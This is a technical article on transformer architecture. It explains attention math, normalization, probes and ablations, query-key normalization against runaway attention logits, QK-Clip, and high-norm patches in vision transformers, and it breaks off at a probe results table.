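# Transformer architecture changes prompted by inspecting internal activations

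## How attention works and what can be measured inside a trained model

The transformer is the neural network design behind today's language models and many vision models. Several times since its introduction in 2017, engineers have found something strange in the numbers inside a transformer and changed the design in response. For each change, the question is whether they understood the fault or only removed the symptom.

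A transformer processes its input as tokens, which are pieces of text in a language model and small square patches of the picture in a vision model. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately.

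### One attention head, step by step

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head carries out the same short calculation. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, set it out in these steps:

1. The head multiplies each token's vector $x$ by three learned matrices. This gives a query $q = xW_Q$, a key $k = xW_K$ and a value $v = xW_V$, all of them much shorter than $x$. Their number of entries, $d_k$, is the head dimension.
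2. For the token it is updating, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token: it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions.
3. The head divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The result is the attention logit, the raw score between one token's query and another's key.
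4. A function called softmax turns the logits $a_1, \dots, a_T$ into weights: $A_j = e^{a_j} / (e^{a_1} + \dots + e^{a_T})$.
5. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Stacking all queries, keys and values into matrices gives the formula in its usual form:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In an attention head of dimension 4, let the query be (1, 2, 0, 1) and let three tokens have the keys (2, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the three tokens' value vectors, multiplied by these weights.

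Without the division, the weights would have been 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The division makes a much greater difference in a real head, as Vaswani and colleagues explained. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Their heads had dimension 64, so typical dot products would be about 8 in size, and dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ brings them back to about 1. They suspected that larger scores push softmax into a region where its gradients, which the network learns from, are extremely small. The formula for the gradient supports this, because a weight $A$ changes with its own logit at the rate $A(1-A)$, which is 0.22 for a weight of 0.67 and only 0.00005 for a weight of 0.99995.

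The divisor is a fixed number, chosen by assuming the entries of the queries and keys have a certain size. The formula does not keep them at that size once training changes $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

### The weights must add up to one

Softmax weights are never negative, and for each token they sum to 1, so a head must always attend to something. This constraint matters in several of the later cases.

Suppose a head has learned to link a pronoun to the name it stands for, and the current token is a comma. None of the three tokens the head can read is relevant, and each gets a logit of −10. Each exponential is about 0.000045, but softmax divides each one by their sum, so each token gets a weight of one third and the head outputs the average of three irrelevant values. The result would be the same if all three logits were 0 or all three were +5, because softmax depends only on the differences between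 logits.

Miller's *Attention Is Off By One* (2023), a blog post he labelled an opinion piece, calls it a bug that softmax makes attention weights sum to 1. He argues that softmax suits a forced choice among alternatives, whereas attention uses it for an annotation that should be optional. As an example, he says that when all $k$ logits fall towards minus infinity, each weight tends to $1/k$. That is true only if the logits stay equal as they fall. Logits of −10, −20 and −30 give the first token a weight of 0.99995, so a head with nothing useful to read may put nearly all its weight on one token. His basic complaint still holds, because the weights sum to 1 in both cases.

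A head can produce almost no output if it puts its attention weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Many researchers explain attention sinks in roughly this way. These are tokens, usually the first in the sequence, that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content.

Language models also apply a mask that sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Nothing comes before the first token, so its attention weight on itself is always exactly 1.

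### Blocks, the residual stream and normalization

Vaswani and colleagues gave each token a vector of 512 entries and used 8 heads of dimension 64 in each attention block. The block joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the results, so it makes sense to examine heads one at a time. They also separated two things that a head does. The queries and keys determine which tokens it reads from, and the values determine what it copies.

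The feed-forward block expands each token's vector separately (from 512 to 2,048 entries in the original design), applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks it again. Many recent language models use a version called SwiGLU, which computes two expanded vectors and multiplies them entry by entry.

The attention and feed-forward blocks each add their output to the token's vector rather than replacing it. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. What a block adds stays in the stream until a later block cancels it, so an abnormal number from an early layer can show up in nearly every layer after it.

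Sums of many terms can grow, so transformers also rescale vectors, an operation known as normalization. The original design did this after each addition, to the stream itself. Most current language models use the layout called pre-norm, in which each block rescales its own input and leaves the stream alone:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\text{Norm}(h))$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector in the stream and $F$ is the attention or feed-forward block. The change was meant to make training more stable. According to *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), the original layout produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, so engineers had to begin with a very small learning rate. With pre-norm, the gradients are well behaved from the start, and the slow opening phase becomes unnecessary. The drawback is that nothing in the design now limits the size of the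 stream between blocks.

The usual rescaling operation today is RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. For a vector with $d$ entries and length $\lVert h \rVert$,

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Implementations also multiply each entry by a learned factor. The older operation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries as well. Zhang and Sennrich guessed that only the rescaling mattered. They dropped the subtraction and got comparable results with 7% to 64% less running time, depending on the model.

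RMSNorm keeps a vector's direction and discards its length, so multiplying the input by 1,000 does not change the output. A block in a pre-norm transformer therefore receives only the direction of the residual stream. Length still has an indirect effect, because the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to a stream vector of length 20 shifts the direction by about 27 degrees, but if the stream vector has length 1,000, the shift is about half a degree. When a few entries are enormous, as with the massive activations found in language models, dividing by the length also shrinks all the other entries towards zero.

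### Measurements that only observe

The simplest thing to measure is the length, or norm, of a token's vector at some layer. This takes very little computation, and outliers are easy to spot. The discovery of image patches with vectors many times longer than their neighbours' led to register tokens, which are extra inputs that carry no image content. However, the norm does not show what a vector encodes or whether anything later in the network depends on its length.

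Attention maps, which show how much weight each token gives to every other in a single head, take more interpreting. Vaswani and colleagues printed some in 2017 and remarked that many heads seemed to follow sentence structure. Averaging over maps can reveal patterns that a single map can't establish. For example, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that one of their models gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average across layers.

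Since at least 2019, researchers have disputed how far attention maps explain a model, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts. One difficulty is that a head's output depends on weight times value, but the map shows only the weight. If a token has a tiny value vector, the head moves almost nothing from it, even where the map shows a bright spot.

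The attention map also doesn't show the size of the logits. A gap of 10 between the top logit and the next gives a weight of nearly 1, and so does a gap of 100, although a head with the larger gap is far harder to change through training. Researchers have to record the logits to see this difference.

Attention entropy condenses one row of a map, the weights of a single token, into a number for how widely the token spreads its attention:

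$$\text{Ent}(A) = -\sum_j A_j \log A_j$$

Three equal weights give an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three tokens. The weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the example give 0.83, and a weight of 1 on a single token gives 0. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked entropy while transformers trained and found that dips coincided with oscillations in the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned vision transformer, the entropy of all its attention layers fell to nearly zero and training diverged. Low entropy is not always a fault, since a head that copies from one particular earlier token should have it.

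A linear probe tests what information a vector holds. The researcher freezes the model, collects its internal vectors and trains a simple classifier to predict some property from them, such as a word's part of speech. Researchers were already training classifiers on word vectors in 2015, and *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear classifier probe as a tool for studying the layers inside a network. A probe's score is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Even vectors from a randomly initialized network can support surprisingly good probes, and a powerful classifier may memorize its training data. One control, due to Hewitt and Liang, scrambles the labels and measures how accurate the probe still is. Linear probes tend to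 do better on this test than more complex ones, which is a good reason to use them.

The more serious limit is that a probe may find information the model never uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a probe could learn to predict a property that was no help for the task the model had learned. A successful probe on an odd-looking token therefore shows only that the information is present, and a failed probe shows only that this kind of classifier could not find it.

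### Interventions

To find out whether an oddity causes anything, researchers have to change it and see what else changes. Zhai and colleagues did this for entropy by training a vision transformer on ImageNet photos and, partway through, dividing all attention logits by 0.1, which makes them ten times larger. (In the three-token example, the logits would go from 2, 1 and 0 to 20, 10 and 0, and the entropy from 0.83 to about 0.0005.) When they did this at epoch 10, early in training, entropy dropped to near zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, but its accuracy ended up below that of an undisturbed run.

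That is much better evidence than the matching curves. It shows that oversized logits are enough to disrupt training early on. I don't think it proves that low entropy is the cause, since multiplying the logits by ten also changes the gradients.

Ablation removes or overwrites one part of a trained model and measures the loss in performance. The result depends on what replaces the missing activations. Zero is the simplest replacement, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that it usually puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, so a large drop in performance may reflect that unfamiliar state rather than the importance of the part. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers the average value over a dataset slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Resampling instead inserts activations that the same part produced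 on other inputs and averages the effects over many such swaps.

Even clean results from interventions on a model's internals can mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews several relevant studies. Makelov and colleagues found that overwriting part of a vector can change a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway instead of the one that normally carries the information. Hase and colleagues found that the layer where an intervention locates a fact in a language model is not a good guide to the layer where editing the fact works best. Others report that many heads and layers can be removed with little loss of performance, which might mean that they do nothing or that other parts do the same job.

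The most expensive test is to train a new model with one design choice changed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, did this repeatedly with a language model of 7 billion parameters, training each version from scratch, in most runs on 100 billion tokens. By examining finished models, they had traced the extreme values in the residual stream to the SwiGLU feed-forward blocks. When they trained models with other feed-forward designs, or with none, extreme values still appeared, though in some versions they were much smaller and built up gradually over several layers. The tracing had correctly located the source of the values in the finished models, but retraining showed that SwiGLU was not the underlying cause.

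Retraining a model without an oddity also cannot show whether the original model depended on it. That requires intervening on the original model. The new model has its whole training run to find another way of doing whatever the original did, so if it performs equally well, this shows only that the design does not need the oddity.

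## Normalizing queries and keys when attention scores grow too large

The divisor in the attention formula suits queries and keys of one particular size, and training can change that size. The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them, so an attention logit is

$$a = \frac{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k \rVert \cos\theta}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

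Training can therefore raise a logit by turning the query and the key towards each other or by making them longer. Lengthening a query multiplies all of its logits by the same factor, so the ranking of the tokens stays the same but the gaps between their logits widen.

In a head of dimension 64, a query and a key that both have length 8 (the length of a vector with 64 entries of size 1) and a cosine of 0.5 between them give a logit of 8 × 8 × 0.5 / √64 = 4. If both vectors become three times as long, the logit rises to 24 × 24 × 0.5 / √64 = 36. If the only other token has a logit of 0, a logit of 4 gives the key's token a weight $A$ of 0.982 and a softmax gradient $A(1-A)$ of about 0.018. With a logit of 36, the gradient is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so if the head has settled on the wrong token, practically no correction reaches it through softmax.

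QK normalization, short for query-key normalization, takes the lengths out of the calculation. The head rescales each query and each key to a fixed length before the dot product and multiplies the result by a learned number $g$, the gain:

$$a = g\,\frac{q}{\lVert q \rVert}\cdot\frac{k}{\lVert k \rVert} = g\cos\theta$$

With a gain of 8, the logit in the example is 4 whether the vectors are 8 or 24 long. A logit of 36 would require a gain of 72. Many implementations instead apply RMSNorm or LayerNorm to the queries and keys and keep the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. RMSNorm rescales each vector to length $\sqrt{d_k}$, so the logit is $\sqrt{d_k}\cos\theta$, equivalent to a gain of 8 when $d_k = 64$. RMSNorm's learned factors, one per entry, then scale the logits as the gain would.

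### A technique from machine translation

Henry, Dachapally and colleagues proposed the method in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020), for translation between languages with little training data. Their models were not diverging, but they suspected that dot products, which have no upper limit, were pushing softmax into a winner-take-all state and so restricting the patterns a head could learn. They gave the example of scores of 760, 752 and 750. The first two differ by about 1%, but softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.9996, the same as it would for scores of 12, 4 and 2.

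Dividing by the lengths creates the opposite problem, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. In a sentence of 75 tokens, a perfect match with a cosine of 1 against 74 tokens with a cosine of 0 would get a weight of only 0.035. This is why the method needs a gain. Henry and colleagues started it at

$$g_0 = \log_2(L^2 - L)$$

where $L$ is the sequence length that 97.5% of the training data does not exceed. In their data $L$ was between 72 and 79, so the gain started at about 12.4, and with that gain the perfect match gets a weight of 0.9997.

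The method was tested on five language pairs and scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The average gain over the previous best model was 0.928 points. Nearly half of that came from Galician to English, the pair with the least data (10,000 sentence pairs), which improved by 2.2 points, while the other four improved by 0.45 to 0.68. The older model also used a different kind of normalization in the rest of the network, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from normalizing the queries and keys.

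Henry and colleagues compared attention maps for four heads of a simpler German-to-English model, with and without normalization. The unnormalized heads concentrated their weight on a few tokens, while the normalized ones spread it more widely. The researchers called this comparison "obviously not systematic" and left the question of why the method helps to further research. They also wondered whether the benefit would disappear with more training data. The method became popular for a different reason, which they had not tested.

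### Logits above 50,000 in a vision transformer

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Google Research built a vision transformer more than five times as large as the previous largest, which had about 4 billion parameters. The team's standard training recipe stopped working at around 8 billion parameters. The loss fell normally at first, but within 2,000 steps it started rising and kept rising.

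The team plotted the attention logits of an 8-billion-parameter model during training and found that they quickly grew past 50,000. In a head of dimension 64, if the cosine between a query and a key is 0.5, both vectors would have to be about 900 long to produce a logit that large. That is more than 100 times the length that the scaling in the attention formula assumes. Softmax then gave almost all the weight to a single token, and the loss and gradients became unstable.

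Their remedy was to normalize the queries and keys:

$$\text{softmax}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\text{LN}(XW^Q)\,\big(\text{LN}(XW^K)\big)^{\top}\right]$$

Here $X$ holds the token vectors and LN is LayerNorm without mean subtraction, which makes it close to RMSNorm. "Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters" credits the idea to work by Justin Gilmer, one of its co-authors, and others. In the 8-billion-parameter comparison, the normalized model did not diverge. The 22-billion-parameter model was then trained with normalization from the start, for 177,000 steps on about 4 billion images. Later papers sometimes say the fault appeared in the 22-billion-parameter model, but the plotted failure is from the smaller one.

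Engineers had already avoided the problem more crudely by lowering the learning rate as models grew. The original vision transformers used a learning rate of 0.001, reduced to 0.0004 for the largest size. With normalized queries and keys, Djolonga and colleagues kept 0.001 at every size they retrained. The advantage over the older recipe grew with model size, which they thought was probably due to the higher learning rate. The normalized models also used lower numerical precision, so this comparison too mixes more than one change.

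This is a fairly clear case of an internal measurement leading to a design change. A rising loss has many possible causes, and the attention logits suggested one. The plot alone doesn't show that large logits caused the divergence, because a model that is already diverging might also produce them. The normalized run is stronger evidence because only the attention calculation changed and the divergence went away.

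### Reproducing the fault in small models

Few groups can afford repeated failed training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the same fault by training small language models on web text at unusually high learning rates. Gilmer also co-wrote this paper, so it is not an entirely independent check, but it extended the finding from image models to language models and tested several explanations.

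For each model size, they trained at seven maximum learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3, and recorded the final loss. They summarized the results as learning-rate sensitivity, the average amount by which the loss exceeds the best loss in the range:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\min(\ell(\eta), \ell_0) - \ell^*\big]$$

Here $\ell(\eta)$ is the final loss at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell^*$ is the best loss in the range, and $\ell_0$ is the loss before training, which caps the penalty for a run that diverges. Without QK normalization, larger models failed at lower learning rates, which explains why the fault had looked like a problem of scale. With QK normalization, a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained even at a learning rate of 0.3, though sensitivity to the learning rate still rose with model size.

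They also recorded the largest logit in each run, which was usually in the first layer. Every run in which it exceeded about 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve to the largest logit at step 2,000 against model size. From the curve for a learning rate of 0.01, they predicted that the next size up, 4.8 billion parameters, would cross the threshold. They then trained that model, and it diverged with a largest logit close to the predicted value, which is better evidence than a plot made after a failure.

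A further test forced the largest logit in a 10-million-parameter model to chosen values. Performance worsened at around 1,000. By 10,000, the loss was higher than with all the attention and feed-forward layers removed, which leaves a model that can predict the next token only from the current one. So extremely large logits are harmful regardless of what produces them.

An attention logit can grow because the query and key vectors get longer or because they line up better. Measurements by Wortsman and colleagues suggest that the vectors got longer and that their alignment did not increase. They hypothesized that the problem comes from the logits depending quadratically on the size of the weights, as in the worked example, where tripling both lengths multiplied the logit by nine.

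They also ruled out some other possible causes. The fault remained when they divided the dot product by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$, when they used a scheme that adjusts learning rates to the width of the network, and even when they replaced softmax with a function that treats each score separately.

Zhai and colleagues had linked unstable training to attention entropy collapse, in which attention entropy falls to near zero. The vision transformer's logits of around 50,000 also produced this collapse. But if training also fails without softmax, when the weights don't have to add up to 1, the collapse can't be a necessary step in the failure. It seems more likely to be a result of applying softmax to oversized logits. Henry and colleagues' explanation, that saturated softmax limits what heads learn, may still be correct for their translation models, which trained to the end.

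### What normalization leaves in place

With QK normalization, the size of the logits no longer depends on the length of the queries and keys, but the query and key weights can still grow. If a head normalizes its queries, multiplying the matrix $W_Q$ by 10 changes neither its outputs nor the loss, so the gradient must be perpendicular to $W_Q$. A perpendicular step always makes a vector longer: a vector of length 10 that moves 1 unit sideways has length 10.05. Under plain gradient descent without weight decay (a small pull of all weights towards zero), the length of $W_Q$, treated as a vector, can therefore only grow.

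This growth is much less dangerous than before. It no longer reaches the attention logits, and a step of the same size changes the direction of larger weights less, so the effective learning rate falls as the weights grow. Still, Wortsman and colleagues traced a second problem to growing weights. The gradients in their largest models became so small that a constant in the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates) outweighed them, which they fixed by lowering the constant. A third problem, in the logits that predict the next token, appeared in models that already had QK normalization and needed a separate fix. QK normalization also doesn't limit the residual stream, where massive activations arise.

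A more direct way to deal with growing weights is to change how fast they learn. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, argue that the size of a logit matters less for stability than how much it changes in one training step. If a step changes the queries by $\Delta Q$ and the keys by $\Delta K$, the logits change by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{Q(\Delta K)^{\top} + (\Delta Q)K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

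The larger the queries, the more a given change in the keys changes the logits, and vice versa. In a head of dimension 64, where dot products are divided by 8, moving a key by 1 unit in the direction of the query changes the logit by 1 if the query has length 8 and by 3 if it has length 24. Growth could therefore become self-reinforcing, because the same learning rate produces larger jumps in the logits as the weights grow.

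Their method, QuacK, makes the learning rate of the query weights inversely proportional to the size of the key weights, and vice versa. They proved that this bounds the largest change in a logit however large the weights become, provided the weights do not shrink towards zero. They then trained language models of about 1 billion parameters at three learning rates. At the lowest, 0.0003, all the methods they compared performed about equally well. At 0.03, a model with no intervention was unstable, and lowering the learning rate of only the query and key weights was enough to stabilize it. Setting that rate by the QuacK rule gave a lower loss than reducing it by a fixed amount.

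I read this as support for Wortsman and colleagues' account, since the intervention left the attention formula alone and slowed updates only to the weights they suspected. It also suggests that normalization is not the only way to address the cause. In ordinary attention, QK normalization reached a slightly lower loss than QuacK, but QuacK trained about 10% faster because it saves two normalizations per attention block. These runs lasted only 5,000 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, on one architecture and one dataset, a limitation Anson and Aitchison acknowledge.

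### Capping, clipping and compressed key caches

Other remedies act on the logits or the weights. Zhai and colleagues split each weight matrix into a single learned scale and a matrix that cannot lengthen any vector. Logit soft-capping limits the logit itself and leaves the queries and keys unchanged. A common form replaces $a$ with $c\tanh(a/c)$, where $c$ is the cap. With a cap of 50, a logit of 4 becomes 3.99 and a logit of 36 becomes 30.8, but logits of 500 and 5,000 both become 50. The curve is flat at those large values, so the head can't learn much from them. Google's Gemma 2 language models (2024) used soft-capping. Qiu and colleagues found that gating a head's output also makes training more stable.

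QK-Clip, which the Kimi Team introduced with its Kimi K2 language model in 2025, shrinks the weights after the fact. As Anson and Aitchison describe it, the training code keeps track of the largest logit each head has produced, $S_{\max}$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$ after every optimizer step:

$$\gamma = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{S_{\max}}\right), \qquad W_Q \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_Q, \qquad W_K \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_K$$

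Suppose the threshold is 100 and a head has produced a logit of 400. Then $\gamma$ is 0.25, and the code halves both matrices, so the same inputs would now give a logit of 100. If the head's logits stay below the threshold, the code leaves the matrices unchanged.

Why would anyone prefer this to QK normalization, which needs no threshold? The reason was memory. When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again, and in long texts this cache becomes a major cost. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, stores a much shorter vector $c_t$ for each token $t$. The key would be $c_tW^K$, but the model never needs to write it out, because

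$$q \cdot (c_t W^K) = \big(q\,(W^K)^{\top}\big)\cdot c_t$$

The model multiplies the current query by the key matrix once and compares the result directly with all the stored short vectors. QK normalization seems to interfere with this, since it needs the length of each full key, which the model no longer computes. QK-Clip avoids this problem by changing only the weights during training, so it adds no computation when the model generates text.

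*QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao et al., 2026) showed that QK normalization is compatible with multi-head latent attention (MLA). RMSNorm divides each key by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned factor that is the same for all tokens. The model can merge the learned factors into the query-side calculation in advance. It computes the full key once, when the token arrives, then stores its root mean square and discards the key. This adds one stored number for each token and group of heads that share keys. The logits are mathematically the same as with ordinary QK normalization.

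Memory use and generation time increase slightly. In a benchmark on one attention layer with the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, the additional numbers increased the cache from 72 to 74 megabytes, and generation became 0.95% to 1.87% slower for texts of 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

Han and colleagues also compared normalization with QK-Clip in training, using MLA models with 400 million parameters and up to 100 billion tokens. The normalized model had a lower loss throughout. Its average accuracy on eight language tasks was 46.33, against 44.75 for the QK-Clip model, and it did better on seven of them. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 14.18 against 16.28. When they raised the learning rate to 0.02 as a stress test, the QK-Clip model failed at step 884, while the normalized model kept learning. Anson and Aitchison, working with different models, found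 that QK-Clip was unstable at a learning rate of 0.03 and did worse than the other methods at 0.003.

This may have something to do with timing. QK-Clip corrects a head only after its logits have crossed the threshold, and at a very high learning rate one step can do a lot of damage. Normalization applies in every calculation, so long vectors never produce oversized logits. But 400 million parameters is tiny compared with the models that use MLA in practice, and Han and colleagues say larger models are needed to find out whether the advantage lasts. We also learn little from the stress tests about the moderate learning rates that developers of large models normally choose.

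### One normalization for all heads or one for each

Developers of open models have not agreed on a single remedy. OLMo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open language model, uses QK normalization. Two open models from 2026 also use it, but it proved limited in both. NCP-ArchPreview is an 8.9-billion-parameter language model built on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, and Kumo Tabular makes predictions from tables of data.

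OLMo 3 normalizes the queries of all the heads in a layer together, as one long vector, and does the same with the keys. The Intern-NCP Team (2026) trained its model this way in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, but the attention logits still kept growing. A few heads had much larger queries and keys than the rest, and the growth came with sharp spikes in the gradients.

Applying RMSNorm across a whole layer limits the total length of its queries and keys, but one head can still have very large logits. The model has 32 heads of dimension 128, or 4,096 entries in total, so RMSNorm gives the full query and key vectors a length of 64 each. If the heads share this length equally, each head's query and key have length 11.3, and its largest possible logit is 11.3 × 11.3 / √128, or 11.3. If one head takes nearly all of the length for both its query and its key, its largest logit is about 64 ×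 64 / √128, or 362. That is 32 times as large, even before the learned factors are applied.

The Intern-NCP Team then looked for the source of the imbalance by comparing AdamW, a widely used optimizer, with Muon, a newer one that adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that no single direction dominates it. A baseline trained with Muon already had the problem, so the new parts of their architecture were not responsible. When they gave each head its own normalization and changed nothing else, both the outlying heads and the logit growth disappeared. They concluded that the main source was the combination of Muon with layer-wise normalization. Muon computes one update for the matrix that holds all the heads, so the heads' updates depend on one another, and the normalization controls only the heads' combined size.

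Wortsman and colleagues found in 2023 that normalizing each head separately worked better than normalizing across the whole width of the model. They used an optimizer other than Muon, so per-head normalization may be better even without Muon, although Muon makes the difference much more visible.

The Intern-NCP Team nevertheless kept layer-wise normalization in its main run for a fair comparison with OLMo 3. That run trained on 5.73 trillion tokens and ended with a lower loss than OLMo 3 on the same data. So growing logits do not always ruin a model. The damage depends on how large they get and how many heads they affect, and the 10,000 threshold from small models is at best a rough guide.

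### When the learned gain grows

Even with per-head normalization, attention scores can grow large again, because the logit is $g\cos\theta$ and training can increase the gain $g$. Han and colleagues note that after normalization the learned factors mainly determine the effective size of the queries and keys. The gain still leaves less room for runaway growth, because it is one number, or one number per entry, that applies to all tokens alike, whereas without normalization any token's vector can become long on its own.

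Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, describe a case where this became a practical problem. Kumo Tabular is a family of transformers that read the labelled rows of a table and predict the labels of the remaining rows. An earlier design, TabICLv2, multiplied the logits by a factor that increased with the number of rows, because softmax otherwise spreads its weight too thinly in a long table. This design was unstable in longer training runs and larger models.

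The team added QK normalization, replaced the old scaling rule with a simpler one, and applied weight decay to the learned scales to pull them towards zero. With all three changes, the runs became stable. The team could also switch from 32-bit numbers to BF16, a 16-bit format, which cut the time for a run of 100,000 steps from 6.95 to 5.08 hours. Because the team made all three changes together, the experiment doesn't show whether QK normalization would have been enough without the weight decay. The team's use of weight decay suggests that they did not want to rely on normalization alone.

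The number format caused a further problem in the models that predict numerical values. When the first stage of training used BF16, the average learned scale in the first layer of the part that compares rows grew to about 30 times its value in FP16, another 16-bit format that is more precise but covers a narrower range. Predictions also became worse. The team used FP16 for that stage and returned to BF16 for the later ones, where BF16 gave lower errors on most of their development datasets.

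If two tokens' cosines differ by 0.05, a normalized head with a gain of 8 puts their logits 0.4 apart, so the better match gets about 1.5 times the weight of the other. Raising the gain 30-fold to 240 widens the gap to 12, and the better match gets more than 100,000 times the weight. At that gain, the head is back in the winner-take-all state that Henry and colleagues wanted to avoid, even though its queries and keys are normalized.

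The report does not explain why lower precision made the scale grow, and it covers one layer of one unusual kind of transformer, so it is too narrow to show that gains generally grow out of control after QK normalization. The case still shows that engineers who add QK normalization have to monitor the gain, because the length of the queries and keys no longer indicates when attention scores are growing too large.

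## Stray high-norm patches in vision transformers and the register tokens that absorb them

Vision transformers with stray high-norm patches trained normally and scored well on standard tests, so the problem was less urgent than oversized attention logits, which stopped models from training. The first sign of it was that another program could no longer make good use of the transformers' output.

### Object discovery worked on DINO and failed on DINOv2

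A vision transformer usually has a class token as an extra input alongside the image patches. This token starts with the same learned values for every image, gathers information from the patches through attention, and ends as a vector that represents the whole image. DINO (2021) trains such a model without labels to give matching outputs for different crops and distortions of the same photo. In the last layer of a DINO model, the class token's attention map tends to follow the outlines of objects.

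LOST, a program from the same year, builds on this to find unlabelled objects. It compares the patches' vectors with one another, picks a starting patch, adds similar patches and draws a box around the region. With DINO, the box overlapped a real object by more than half in 61.9% of images from VOC 2007, a standard set of photos.

DINOv2 (2023), the stronger successor to DINO, produced patch vectors that were very good for estimating depth and for segmentation, which assigns every part of an image to a category. But when Darcet, Oquab and colleagues ran the object-discovery method LOST on a DINOv2 model in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), it scored only 35.3.

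"Vision Transformers Need Registers" reports that the class token's attention maps in DINOv2 have bright spots in uninformative areas such as plain background. The same spots appear in DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images, and OpenCLIP, which learns from images with captions. They do not appear in DINO, whose clean maps had made the object-discovery method LOST possible.

### Patches ten times longer than the rest

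At the output of DINOv2, most patch vectors had a norm between 0 and 100, but those at the spots had norms roughly ten times higher than normal. The two groups were far enough apart for Darcet and colleagues to separate them with a hand-picked cutoff of 150, which would differ for other models. In DINOv2, 2.37% of patches exceeded the cutoff, or about six in an image of 256 patches.

Vectors this long can easily cause false matches when a program compares patches by their dot products. Two ordinary patches of length 50 with a cosine of 0.8 have a dot product of 2,000. If an unrelated patch of length 500 has a cosine of only 0.1 with one of them, their dot product is 2,500, so the unrelated patch looks like the better match.

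Darcet and colleagues found that in the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, the long vectors separated from the rest at around layer 15. They appeared only after about a third of training. Among six model sizes, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had them.

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because DeiT-III and OpenCLIP had spots at the smaller Base size. But it does complicate the comparison with DINO, because the plots of vector lengths show a Base-size DINO next to the giant DINOv2, and a Base-size DINOv2 has no high-norm patches either.

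Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours before any layer had processed them. The patches that later became high-norm tokens were very similar to their neighbours, as patches of sky or wall would be. They were also more common near the edges of the image, probably because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Their positions also formed vertical stripes, which the researchers traced to the way the original DINOv2 code resized its position information. Correcting the resizing removed the stripes but not the high-norm patches.

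### Probing the odd patches

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on high-norm and ordinary patch vectors to find out what the high-norm ones contained. Two probes tested for local information, one by predicting the patch's position in the image and the other by reconstructing its pixels. Others tested for global information by predicting what the whole image showed from a single patch vector, chosen at random from either the high-norm or the ordinary group.

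| Probe | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (accuracy, %) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Pixel reconstruction (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet category (accuracy, %) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Aircraft model (accuracy, %) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car model (accuracy, %) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

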